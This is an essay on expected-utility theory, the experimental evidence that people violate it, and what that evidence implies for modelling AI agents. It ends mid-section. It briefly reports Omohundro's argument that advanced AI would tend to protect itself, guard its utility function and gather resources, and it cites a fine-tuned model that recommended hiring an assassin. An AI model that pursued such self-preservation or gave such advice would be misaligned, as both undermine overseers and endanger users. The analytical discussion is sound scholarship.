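# What the failures of rational-agent models of people imply for agent models of AI

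## The expected-utility model and why human evidence bears on AI

Expected-utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome of an action a number, the outcome's utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. Daniel Bernoulli had the central idea in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it axioms in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to situations in which nobody knows the objective odds. Economists have used the theory both as a standard for how people ought to choose and as a description of how they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it remains the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to whatever ends one has.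 It has a much worse record as a description of people, and decades of experiments have documented where it fails.

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume a system that chooses as an expected-utility maximiser, then work out what it would do. Researchers have tested this assumption longest on people, so evidence about human choice is a natural place to look for the model's weaknesses. It is much less obvious that a machine would depart from the model in the same ways.

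### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

The basic object in the theory is a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A job offer is a lottery in this sense, and so is a choice of route to the airport. The expected utility of a lottery L is

EU(L) = Σ p·u(x)

where x runs over the possible outcomes, p is the probability that L gives to x, and u(x) is the utility of x. An agent fits the model if it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

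The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show where utilities come from. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, we can find Bangkok's by offering her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses. We adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the two. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4, because 1/4·0 + 3/4·1 = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. If we had put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4. Only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful, so comparing two travellers' scales can't show whether one wants Cardiff more than the other does.

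Once we have measured this traveller's utilities, the model makes predictions that can fail. A coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375 for her. A 40% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has 0.4, so she should take the second. If she takes the first, no assignment of utilities fits all of her choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if some utility function exists by which the agent ranks lotteries in order of expected utility. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam to rank Cardiff above Amsterdam. Continuity requires that some mixture of the best and the worst option be exactly as good as the one in between. The traveller's 3/4 relied on this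 axiom. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, not change their order. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, for example, she must also prefer a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff to one between Amsterdam and Cardiff, because both flips give the same chance of Cardiff. An agent's coherence is the degree to which its choices satisfy the four axioms.

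The theorem concerns whether an agent's choices fit the expected-utility model, whatever process produces them. A person could therefore satisfy the axioms without ever multiplying anything by a probability, and even a computer that does this constantly could violate them.

People have questioned each axiom. Completeness would require a person to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, but it is not clear that a reasonable person must be able to do this. If preference is defined as whatever the agent chooses, as some economists define it, completeness holds automatically, since anyone forced to pick will pick something. A language model that has to answer "A" or "B" will also pick something, but its answer alone does not establish that it compared the options. Continuity conflicts with many people's insistence that they would accept no risk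 of death for $10, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is the axiom that people break in the best-known experiments. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent with circular preferences poorer.

The axioms also rule nothing out if outcomes can be described as finely as we like. Suppose the traveller does choose Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff. A defender of the model can reply that "Amsterdam when Cardiff was on offer" is a different outcome from "Amsterdam when Bangkok was on offer", and under those descriptions her choices violate no axiom. With enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, any behaviour maximises some utility function. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility therefore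 has content only if we settle beforehand what counts as the same outcome, whether the agent is an AI system or a shopper.

Maximising expected utility is also different from maximising expected value, the average payout in money or points. In Bernoulli's example, a casino tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the average payout (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected value is infinite. Yet no one would pay very much to play, as Naudé (2023) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*. Bernoulli's solution was that each further dollar matters less than the one before. If utility grows as the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as $4 in hand. An agent whose utility curve bends in this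 way is averse to risk but still satisfies the axioms. An expected-value maximiser is the special case in which the curve is a straight line, so it is not in itself incoherent for a person or a program to turn down a gamble with a favourable average.

### Three claims that "rational agent" runs together

People who call an agent rational may mean that its choices are consistent, that its beliefs are accurate, or that it pursues only its own gain or some other single end. The axioms concern only consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a minimal account of rationality, which leaves open which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

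Savage proved that if an agent's choices satisfy his axioms, an observer can recover both a utility function and a probability function from those choices. The probabilities represent the beliefs the agent acts on, which may be wrong. For example, a gambler who is convinced that red is more likely after a run of black can satisfy the axioms and still lose all his money.

The model also leaves the agent's goals open. The short post *Rational != Self-interested* (2014) warns against equating rationality with self-interest. It gives the example of students who were building a program to display statistical results and were focused on other people's preferences. They were choosing means to make things convenient for someone else. A single utility function can also include several goals, such as friendship, chess and clean air, provided that the agent trades them off consistently.

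If the three claims are not kept separate, evidence against one gets counted against the others. An experiment in which people give money to strangers refutes the claim that people are selfish, but it doesn't refute the axioms. When a language model states a falsehood with great confidence, it shows a fault in its beliefs, but this alone doesn't show whether it is coherent. The opposite mistake, counting evidence for one claim as evidence for the others, matters more for AI safety. Showing that a system's choices are coherent would not show that the system is ruthless or that it wants only one thing.

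### How AI researchers took the model over

AI had its own versions of the utility function from early on. Naudé lists reward functions, objective functions and loss functions among the equivalents. A loss function has the sign reversed, because a training algorithm minimizes loss while an economic agent maximizes utility. This describes the training process. Whether the trained network ranks outcomes by the same function is a separate and important question.

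In *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would come to approximate rational economic behaviour. Unless their builders took countermeasures, he argued, such systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their utility functions and gather resources. He had set out the reasoning at length a year earlier in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007). There he conceded that *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, is a poor model of human beings, but predicted that economic theory would be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people".

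Omohundro granted that a system with a complicated history has no particular reason to obey the axioms, but argued that violating them wastes resources. A system with circular preferences between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley will keep driving from one to the next, using up time and fuel with no benefit by its own standards. He called this kind of flaw a vulnerability. Evolution removes the vulnerabilities that animals actually run into and leaves the rest. His example was a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered bumpers. He argued that a self-improving AI, by contrast, would inspect its own design for vulnerabilities that nobody had yet exploited and remove them. Once none were left, the AI would, by the theorem, behave as an expected-utility maximiser.

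The argument assumes a system that can find its own inconsistencies, can remove them and judges the repair worthwhile. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published transcript of a March 2008 lecture, adds the condition that the repair not use too many resources. If a system's dispositions come instead from a training process that other people run, the argument needs some reason to think that training removes the same inconsistencies.

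Later in 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared a blog, disagreed about what economics can contribute here. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's forecasts were full of "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only cheaper and more numerous, and he wanted to examine how the minds inside those boxes worked. He thought that human brains are the haphazard product of evolution and that most of their faults are not limits on intelligence as such. In his view, a designed mind could therefore be larger, faster and differently built, and a model that held the mind fixed would miss what mattered most.

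Hanson replied with amusement in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (2008). Economists are used to hearing that their agents are not human enough. Hanson wrote that economists by default assume people who are identical and risk-neutral, live forever, have selfish, material and stable desires, know everything and make no mental mistakes. He added that agents this simple could about as easily be machines as people, and that an economist would seldom know the difference. The list includes all three meanings of "rational" (no mistakes, full knowledge, selfish desires). It also includes risk neutrality, which makes the agents expected-value maximisers and which the axioms do not require.

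Hanson was right about the models, but his reply does not fully answer the complaint, because an abstraction that omits everything peculiar to humans also omits everything peculiar to machines. He partly conceded this by listing what a better model might add: AIs could copy themselves, save backups, run at different speeds, trade parts of their minds, and open those minds to inspection to prove that they meant what they said. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about goals. Yudkowsky held that an economy of truly selfish people would collapse or need vastly more policing, while Hanson thought somewhat more policing would be enough. The most useful part of the exchange is Hanson's test for any model: ask which of its false assumptions would mislead most in the case at hand. Nobody had an answer for AI agents in 2008, because there were hardly any agents to examine.

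In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2015, Parkes and Wellman described AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they named *machina economicus* and did not expect to be perfect. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview released with the article, Parkes said that AI would face problems nobody can solve optimally, and that economists would then have to decide how to model its departures from rationality. He gave the example of poker, where researchers had taken decades to essentially solve one variety, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. He concluded that *machina economicus* might need its own economic theories.

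A decade later, economists had actual AI agents to think about. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give four reasons for not simply applying the existing models of people to AI, but first explain why those models seem to fit so well. Developers build AI systems by optimisation. Several experiments had also found that large language models made choices consistent with expected utility. When their choices departed from it, they sometimes showed the same biases as people, which is not surprising in systems that learn from human writing.

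- The evidence is thin. Other researchers had challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences at all, and few had studied whether they have stable beliefs. The best model in one 2024 test of strategic economic reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing.
- The technology changes quickly, so findings about one generation may not hold for the next. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is itself a case in point: it reveals little about the much stronger models of late 2026.
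- Small differences between people and AI agents can grow when many agents interact. If AI shopping assistants make independent errors that average out, prices in a large market stay informative. If the assistants all lean towards the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want.
- Nobody can take for granted that an AI agent is optimising what its builders intended. Hadfield and Koh cite a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. It went on to recommend hiring an assassin to a user with marital troubles.

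The last reason seems the most important, because more ordinary data would not remove it. An economist studying a firm can usually assume that it seeks to make a profit, but there is no comparably safe assumption about the goals of a trained network.

### Two quick inferences, and a slower one

Two shortcuts from people to AI are popular, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

One argument is that AI can be both capable and inconsistent because people are. People have built cities and split the atom without satisfying the expected-utility axioms, so an agent can evidently achieve a great deal without being coherent. Anyone who claims that capable agents must be expected-utility maximisers has to explain why people are not a counterexample. But the human case shows only that the combination is possible, not how likely it is in a machine or whether it would last at levels of ability well beyond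 the human. If people are inconsistent because they tire or have only minutes to decide, we can infer little from them about a system without those limits.

The other shortcut is to reason that human failures are quirks of evolved brains, so AI will lack them. Omohundro came close to this when he said that people behave irrationally only in situations that were rare during their evolution. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for letting AI agents trade over a blockchain, contrasts humans, who have cognitive biases and limited working memory, with machines free of emotional bias and fatigue. Naudé applies the idea to people's dislike of bets with unknown odds. One proposed remedy is to screen out agents who show this dislike, and he suggests that choosing AI agents does the screening automatically because they are not human.

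Being non-human is not enough to exempt an AI system from human failures, because some of them may have less to do with neurons than with the problems brains have to solve. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that many features of human thought follow from limited time, limited computation and limited communication between minds. Griffiths derives from these constraints people's rapid learning, their habit of breaking problems into parts and their reliance on culture that accumulates over generations. He also uses the constraints as a guide to where artificial intelligence may differ. An AI system has far more computation than a brain in some respects, but the amount is finite, and Naudé himself says that machines are also only boundedly rational. A system that learns from human text can also acquire human biases from it, whatever hardware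 it runs on.

One could also drop the comparison with people and study AI agents as economic actors in their own right, as *AI Agent Economics* (2026) does. Its agents needed energy to keep running and, without explicit economic instructions, produced, traded and negotiated over access to opportunities. Such direct observation is indispensable, but it is not enough by itself because the next generation of agents may behave differently, which is Hadfield and Koh's second objection. Hadfield and Koh try to address this problem by looking for differences between humans and AI that do not depend on the details of a model's design.

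A human failure carries over to an AI system if its cause is also present in that system. Exhaustion at the end of a long day can make a person choose badly, but that gives no reason to expect the same from a program. A program can run out of time, however, so there is some reason to expect it to share the failures people show when they have more options than they can compare in the time available. Applying this rule requires evidence that experimenters have identified the cause of the human failure and that the cause operates in the machine strongly enough to matter. Psychologists still argue over the causes of several well-known failures, so for those the rule yields a conditional prediction at best.

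Four causes of these human failures need examining. The first is limited computation, which forces any finite agent to take shortcuts. The second is learning from experience, where an agent sees only a sample of what could happen and may see rare events too seldom or not at all. The third is human text and human raters, from which language models learn what to say and which answers people reward. The fourth is the human body, with its emotions and limited lifespan. The third needs particular care because a language model can copy a habit from human writing even if it has no counterpart to what produced the habit in people, such as fear. A system without any of the four causes would lack those human failures, but it could still be incoherent for other reasons.

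## Where the model fails for people, and by how much

The best-known counterexample to the expected-utility model is a pair of questions that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. They test independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of the two a person prefers. Many people answer in a way that no utility function can reproduce, but the proportion depends heavily on the stakes and the wording. Researchers have since found several other failures, and most of these also vary widely in size between experiments.

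### The Allais problem

Allais first asked people to choose between

- A: 100 million francs for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million francs, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing

and then between

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million francs, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million francs, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Either choice seems reasonable by itself. A 1% risk of ending up with nothing is alarming when the alternative is a certain fortune, whereas chances of 10% and 11% feel almost the same. To see that the two choices cannot both maximise expected utility, set the utility of nothing at 0 and write u(100) and u(500) for the utilities of the two prizes. Someone who prefers A to B has

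u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100)

which simplifies to 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500). Someone who prefers D to C has 0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100). These contradict each other whatever the utilities are. It doesn't help to suppose that the person is very averse to risk, because u can already take any shape.

Each gamble can be described by what it pays on 100 lottery tickets. On 89 of the tickets, A and B both pay 100 million, while C and D both pay nothing. On each of the other 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Because both options in each pair pay the same on the 89 tickets, independence requires anyone who chooses A over B to choose C over D.

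In 1989 John Conlisk put the problem to 236 students, with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) includes his results in a review of such experiments. About 44% of the students chose A and D, 7% made the opposite mistake by choosing B and C, and 50% answered consistently. If the students had chosen by coin flip, half would also have answered consistently, since two of the four possible pairs fit the model, but the two inconsistent pairs would have been equally common. Instead, A and D was more than six times as common as B and C.

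People who handle risk for a living make the same choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a version that depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. One option always paid $25,000. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Of the managers, 68% chose the certain $25,000. When both options instead paid nothing below 30 points, with the other payoffs unchanged, 77% chose the one that could pay $75,000. Over half the managers (53%) made both choices. They were given no odds and could use their own beliefs about the market, but no such beliefs make the two choices consistent.

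According to Mongin (2017), Allais's argument was about how a rational person may choose, and decision theorists began using the problem mainly as evidence against the theory's descriptive accuracy only in the late 1970s. One can also defend choosing A and D by treating ending up with nothing after turning down a certain fortune as a worse outcome than just ending up with nothing. This makes the answers consistent, but, as usual with such redescriptions, the model then rules out very little.

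### The same sums as gains or as losses

Allais's questions involve different lotteries, but *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) reports opposite majority choices between lotteries with identical final amounts. One group imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing, and 84% took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between a total of 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

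Call the person's existing wealth w. In both problems the safe option leaves her with w + 1,500, and the gamble leaves her with w + 1,000 or w + 2,000 at even odds. The first majority therefore requires

u(w + 1,500) > ½·u(w + 1,000) + ½·u(w + 2,000)

and the second requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. If the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people would have to contradict themselves, because 84% and 69% overlap by that much. This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by describing the same options differently.

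Framing effects seem to undermine the idea that people have a stable ranking of outcomes more than the Allais problem does. A person who chooses A and D may have a considered dislike of losing a sure thing, and might stand by those choices after seeing the algebra. It is much harder to defend valuing w + 1,500 differently depending on which number the experimenter mentioned first.

### Prospect theory in numbers

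Kahneman and Tversky devised prospect theory to describe such choices. It keeps the expected-utility recipe of multiplying and adding but changes what goes into it. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually the person's present position, and a decision weight replaces each probability. In the 1992 version the value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^β for losses

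and the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and certain amounts. The median of both α and β was 0.88, so the value curve flattens slightly as gains or losses grow. The median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25. The weighting parameter was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

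With 0.61 in the formula, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5% and a 50% chance gets 42%. Moving from 10% to 11% adds less than one percentage point of weight, while moving from 99% to certainty adds almost nine. This difference lets the theory account for the Allais choices. For gambles with several prizes, the 1992 version applies the formula to the chance of getting each prize or a better one, and uses the differences between the results as weights. Without this step, the theory could predict that people choose a gamble that is worse in every respect.

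As an example, take an even chance of $100 or nothing. The value of $100 is 100^0.88 = 57.5, and multiplying by the weight of 0.42 gives 24.2. The certain amount with that value is about $37. The students' median price was $36, meaning that they found the gamble about as good as $36 in hand. Expected utility can match this too, if we choose the curve u(x) = x^0.68. The two theories diverge when the same formulas have to price other chances of the same $100:

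| Chance of $100 | Average payout | Expected utility with x^0.68 | Prospect theory | Students' median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $1 | $10 | $14 |
| 25% | $25 | $13 | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $37 | $36 |
| 75% | $75 | $66 | $53 | $52 |
| 95% | $95 | $93 | $77 | $78 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because prospect theory has more parameters and Tversky and Kahneman fitted them to these same students. An odd enough utility curve could also fit all five prices. But no utility curve can fit both those prices and the students' median price of $9 for a 10% chance of $50. The prices for $100 imply that u(36) is half of u(100) and that u(14) is a twentieth of it. Since $50 is better than $36, u(50) must be more than half of u(100). The $9 price implies that u(9) is a tenth of u(50), so u(9) must be more than a twentieth of u(100), which means $9 would have to be worth more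 than $14.

The prices follow a four-part pattern. People seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain, as when they buy lottery tickets, and avoid it when they have a small chance of a loss, as when they buy insurance. When the gain or loss is likely, they avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. Tversky and Kahneman found all four parts in 22 of the 25 students.

Loss aversion shows up in gambles that mix gains with losses. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only with an even chance of winning at least $202. This ratio isn't the same as λ. If we put all the median parameters into the formulas, the required gain is about $274, so any estimate of λ depends on the curve and the weights that researchers fit alongside it.

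An agent could dislike losses this strongly without violating any axiom if its utility curve had a kink at one fixed level of wealth, but people's kink moves. The students judged an even chance of losing $50 or winning $112 to be as good as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to the other three payoffs and asked what should replace the $112. Adding $70 to the earlier answer gives $182, but the median answer was $149. The students demanded much less compensation for the worse outcome when none of the payoffs was a loss.

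### Preference reversals and unknown odds

Prospect theory does not capture preference reversal, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that this happens often. In a typical pair, one bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first bet but set a higher minimum price for selling the second.

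Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If those prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, she is indifferent between the long shot and $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and is indifferent between $3.50 and the safe bet. By transitivity she should prefer the long shot, so her choice of the safe bet makes her preferences circular. Preference reversals may therefore be a more basic failure than Allais's problem, which doesn't violate transitivity. Alternatively, people may use different features of a bet to choose than to price, in which case there may be no single ranking behind the two answers. Tversky and Kahneman listed preference reversals among the violations that experimenters had found both with and without monetary incentives.

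People also treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In the experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, they prefer betting on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls over one with an unknown mixture. If they prefer the known urn whichever colour wins, they act as though red and green each had a probability below one half in the unknown urn. No probability function allows that, so the choices conflict with Savage's version of the theory.

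### How well the findings hold up

The 1979 experiments have replicated well, unlike many famous results in psychology. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) tested 17 of the original items on 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 items matched the original result, including one on which neither study found a clear preference. Of the 13 theoretically important contrasts between items, 12 held. The contrast between the 1,000-pound and 2,000-pound problems held in every country, this time with the same people answering both.

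However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. One item was a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. In the paired item, both probabilities were divided by four, so the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, this division cannot change which option a person prefers. In 1979, most people chose the certain 3,000 in the first item, but 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. In the replication, only 51% chose the 20% chance, but responses to the two items differed because people still preferred the certain 3,000.

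The weakest finding was the reflection effect, people's tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. It replicated in 73% of item-country combinations, while all the other effects replicated everywhere. One of the failures to replicate is less serious because participants split evenly between the two gambles over gains, so they had no preference to reverse when the gambles became losses.

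Across the 13 contrasts, Ruggeri and colleagues calculated that expected utility could account for about 44% of the pairs of choices and prospect theory for 91%. Each pair consists of two questions with two options each, so there are four possible combinations of answers. Expected utility allows two of them, and prospect theory allows those two and one more, so people choosing at random would score 50% and 75%. On these items, expected utility therefore did about six points worse than chance, and prospect theory did 16 points better. Individuals also differed a lot. The most common number of contrasts on which a person followed prospect theory and violated expected utility was five out of 13.

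The accepted draft of a review of Allais experiments by Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulates 83 experiments with 9,152 observations, two more experiments than the published version. The share of participants who answered consistently with expected utility ranged from 26% to 95% across experiments, so no single rate describes how often people violate the independence axiom.

How often people choose consistently depends partly on the stakes. In one study that the review covers, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller asked Dutch adults about imaginary prizes of over $5 million, and 51% answered consistently. When the top prize was about $28, still imaginary, 79% did. Among students in a laboratory, the figure rose from 64% to 95%. Consistency also depends on how the lotteries are presented. When Conlisk stated the overall probabilities, 44% of his students chose A and D. When he laid out the same lotteries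 as a sequence of steps for a separate group, only 11% did, and 72% were consistent.

It is less clear whether payment matters. Tversky and Kahneman thought that it made no important difference. In the pooled experiments, people chose A and D about twice as often with imaginary money as with real money, but real prizes are nearly always smaller, so prize size could also explain the difference. After allowing for prize size and other features of design, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that real money made this pattern about ten percentage points less common. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for similarities between experiments by the same research team.

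Some experiments find the reverse of the Allais paradox. Allais's option B takes 11% of probability away from the middle prize and moves nearly all of it to the top prize. When experimenters instead divide that probability about equally between the top prize and nothing, more people choose B and C than A and D. In one such experiment, 56% chose B and C and 3% chose A and D. Blavatskyy and colleagues conclude that the Allais paradox is fragile, and they are right about the direction of the effect. But choosing B and C violates independence just as choosing A and D does, so these experiments give little support to expected utility. They are also evidence against any rival theory that always predicts A and D.

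In a companion review, *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) re-examined 143 designs with 14,909 observations. They found that the common-ratio effect, which is tested with items that divide both probabilities by the same number, also varied systematically with how researchers ran the experiment.

The dispute over loss aversion is mainly about its size. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 1.820 and 2.102. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) used 17 studies of lotteries with both gains and losses and estimated 1.31, according to Healthcare Economist's comparison of the two papers, *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect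 Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). If we ignore the value function's curvature and probability weighting, a person would need a prize of about $196 to accept an even chance of losing $100 at the higher estimate, and $131 at the lower one.

The two analyses drew on different sets of studies, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Brown and colleagues included work from economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, whereas the smaller analysis covered only one kind of task. The average may also depend on who takes part. Wang and Camerer (2024) report three surveys, representative of the US population and with real money at stake, in which about half of 3,000 people accepted gambles that would lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had classed 70–90% of participants as loss averse. Loss aversion was also more common among people with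 high cognitive ability, which would be surprising if it were a simple error. It seems safest to say that many people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and that 2.25 is too high for a general-purpose estimate.

### Consistency in less carefully chosen problems

These percentages don't measure how often people violate the model in ordinary life, because researchers chose the items to expose failures. Kahneman and Tversky described their problems as selected illustrations of a series of effects, and Blavatskyy and colleagues call Allais's example a stress test. In many everyday choices, one option is better on every count or much better on average, so almost any theory predicts the choice correctly. An agent could therefore fail every item in the 1979 questionnaire and still behave like an expected-utility maximiser most of the time.

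A fairer test gives people many choices that nobody designed to cause mistakes. In the budget-line test, a participant divides money between two accounts, X and Y, knowing that a coin flip will decide which one pays out. The prices of the accounts change from round to round. Suppose she has 100 to spend in each round. In one round, a unit of X costs 1 and a unit of Y costs 2, and she spends the full 100 on 20 of X and 40 of Y. In another round, the prices are swapped, and she spends the full 100 on 40 of X and 20 of Y. In each round, the bundle she chose in the other round would have cost only 80, so she passed it up when she could easily afford it. Her choices imply that she prefers each bundle to the other.

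The efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the fraction to which we must cut her budgets to remove the contradiction. Here that is 0.80, because with less than 80 to spend, she could not have afforded either bundle she rejected. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 25 such rounds to about 1,200 Dutch adults and found an average of 0.88. Participants with higher scores also tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers accounted for income and education.

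An average of 0.88 suggests that people's choices are only moderately inconsistent. But the index measures how closely a person's choices fit any ranking of the bundles in which more money is better, not how closely they conform to expected utility. Someone who violated the independence axiom in every round could score 1. So could someone who always bought only X, even when X was more expensive and she could have bought the same chance of a larger sum by switching to Y.

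*Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested all the axioms together, person by person and without assuming any particular utility curve. Violations of independence were generally small compared with violations of two more basic requirements, that people rank their options consistently and that they prefer a better chance of more money. This is a problem for most alternatives to expected utility, which drop independence but keep the other axioms. Independence is not the main problem, though seventy years of attention to it since Allais may have made it look that way.

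Some of the basic failures may be random noise. When Tversky and Kahneman's students priced six gambles again in a later session, the average correlation between their two sets of prices was only 0.55. A person whose answers vary that much will sometimes contradict herself even without a systematic bias.

Joshua Peterson and colleagues published the broadest comparison of theories in *Science* in 2021. They collected people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment, and used neural networks to find the best version of each theory. One network could learn any utility curve but had to use the true probabilities, as expected utility requires. Another could also learn any weighting of probabilities, as in prospect theory. The expected-utility network predicted much of what people chose, but less accurately than the prospect-theory network. Both did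 worse than networks in which a gamble's value could depend on the other gamble in the pair. If people do evaluate options this way, no utility curve will fully describe their choices, because an option's value can change with the alternative.

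## Failures caused by limited computation

To work out what a gamble is worth, a person has to do several sums and keep the results in mind. This takes effort, so people often rely on a rough impression instead. Some of their departures from the expected-utility model may come from these impressions. Those departures would be mistakes in calculation that reveal little about what people want, and there would be no reason to expect them in an AI system that does the calculation properly.

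### Shortcuts as the best use of limited effort

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that a rational way of deciding has to suit the mind that uses it as well as the problem. Economists call this idea bounded rationality. Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second one she looks at because it always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without checking whether a later one is better. She might have chosen differently if the list had been reversed, which could not happen if she ranked all seven by utility.

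Bounded rationality can explain too much, since a theorist can blame almost any mistake on some limit or other. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a stricter version. The theorist has to specify which mental operations a person can carry out and what they cost, and then find the best procedure available:

h* = the h that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

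Here h ranges over the procedures the brain can run, and the cost is the value of the time and attention that h takes away from other uses. Suppose a careful comparison of two gambles earns $10 on average but uses $3 worth of effort, while a glance earns $8 and uses $0.50. The glance is better, because it nets $7.50 rather than $7. If the prizes were ten times as large and the effort stayed the same, the careful comparison would be better, netting $97 rather than $79.50. People don't have to do this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of it.

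The standard came from AI research, where it is called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. The standard therefore applies to AI systems without any analogy to the brain.

Resource rationality can explain some otherwise puzzling behaviour. A person with limited attention benefits from concentrating on the outcomes that matter most, often the best and the worst, which could explain why people buy lottery tickets and fear flying. Limited attention can also explain why adding a third option sometimes makes people more likely to choose one of the original two, which should not happen if every option has a fixed utility.

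But a theorist who can freely choose how much to penalize computation can make any mistake look optimal, much as a defender of expected utility can rescue any choice by redescribing the outcomes. Lieder and Griffiths call their approach a methodological device and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Some evidence counts against the idea that they are. When experimenters reward people for judging quickly and accurately which way a set of dots is moving, people watch the dots for longer than is optimal. The Allais experiments also don't fit the idea well, because larger imaginary prizes made people less consistent, although an imaginary prize gives nobody a reason to think harder.

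### How noise can look like caution

Rough impressions take little computation, but they are noisy. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) shows that a person who handled this noise optimally would seem to dislike risk.

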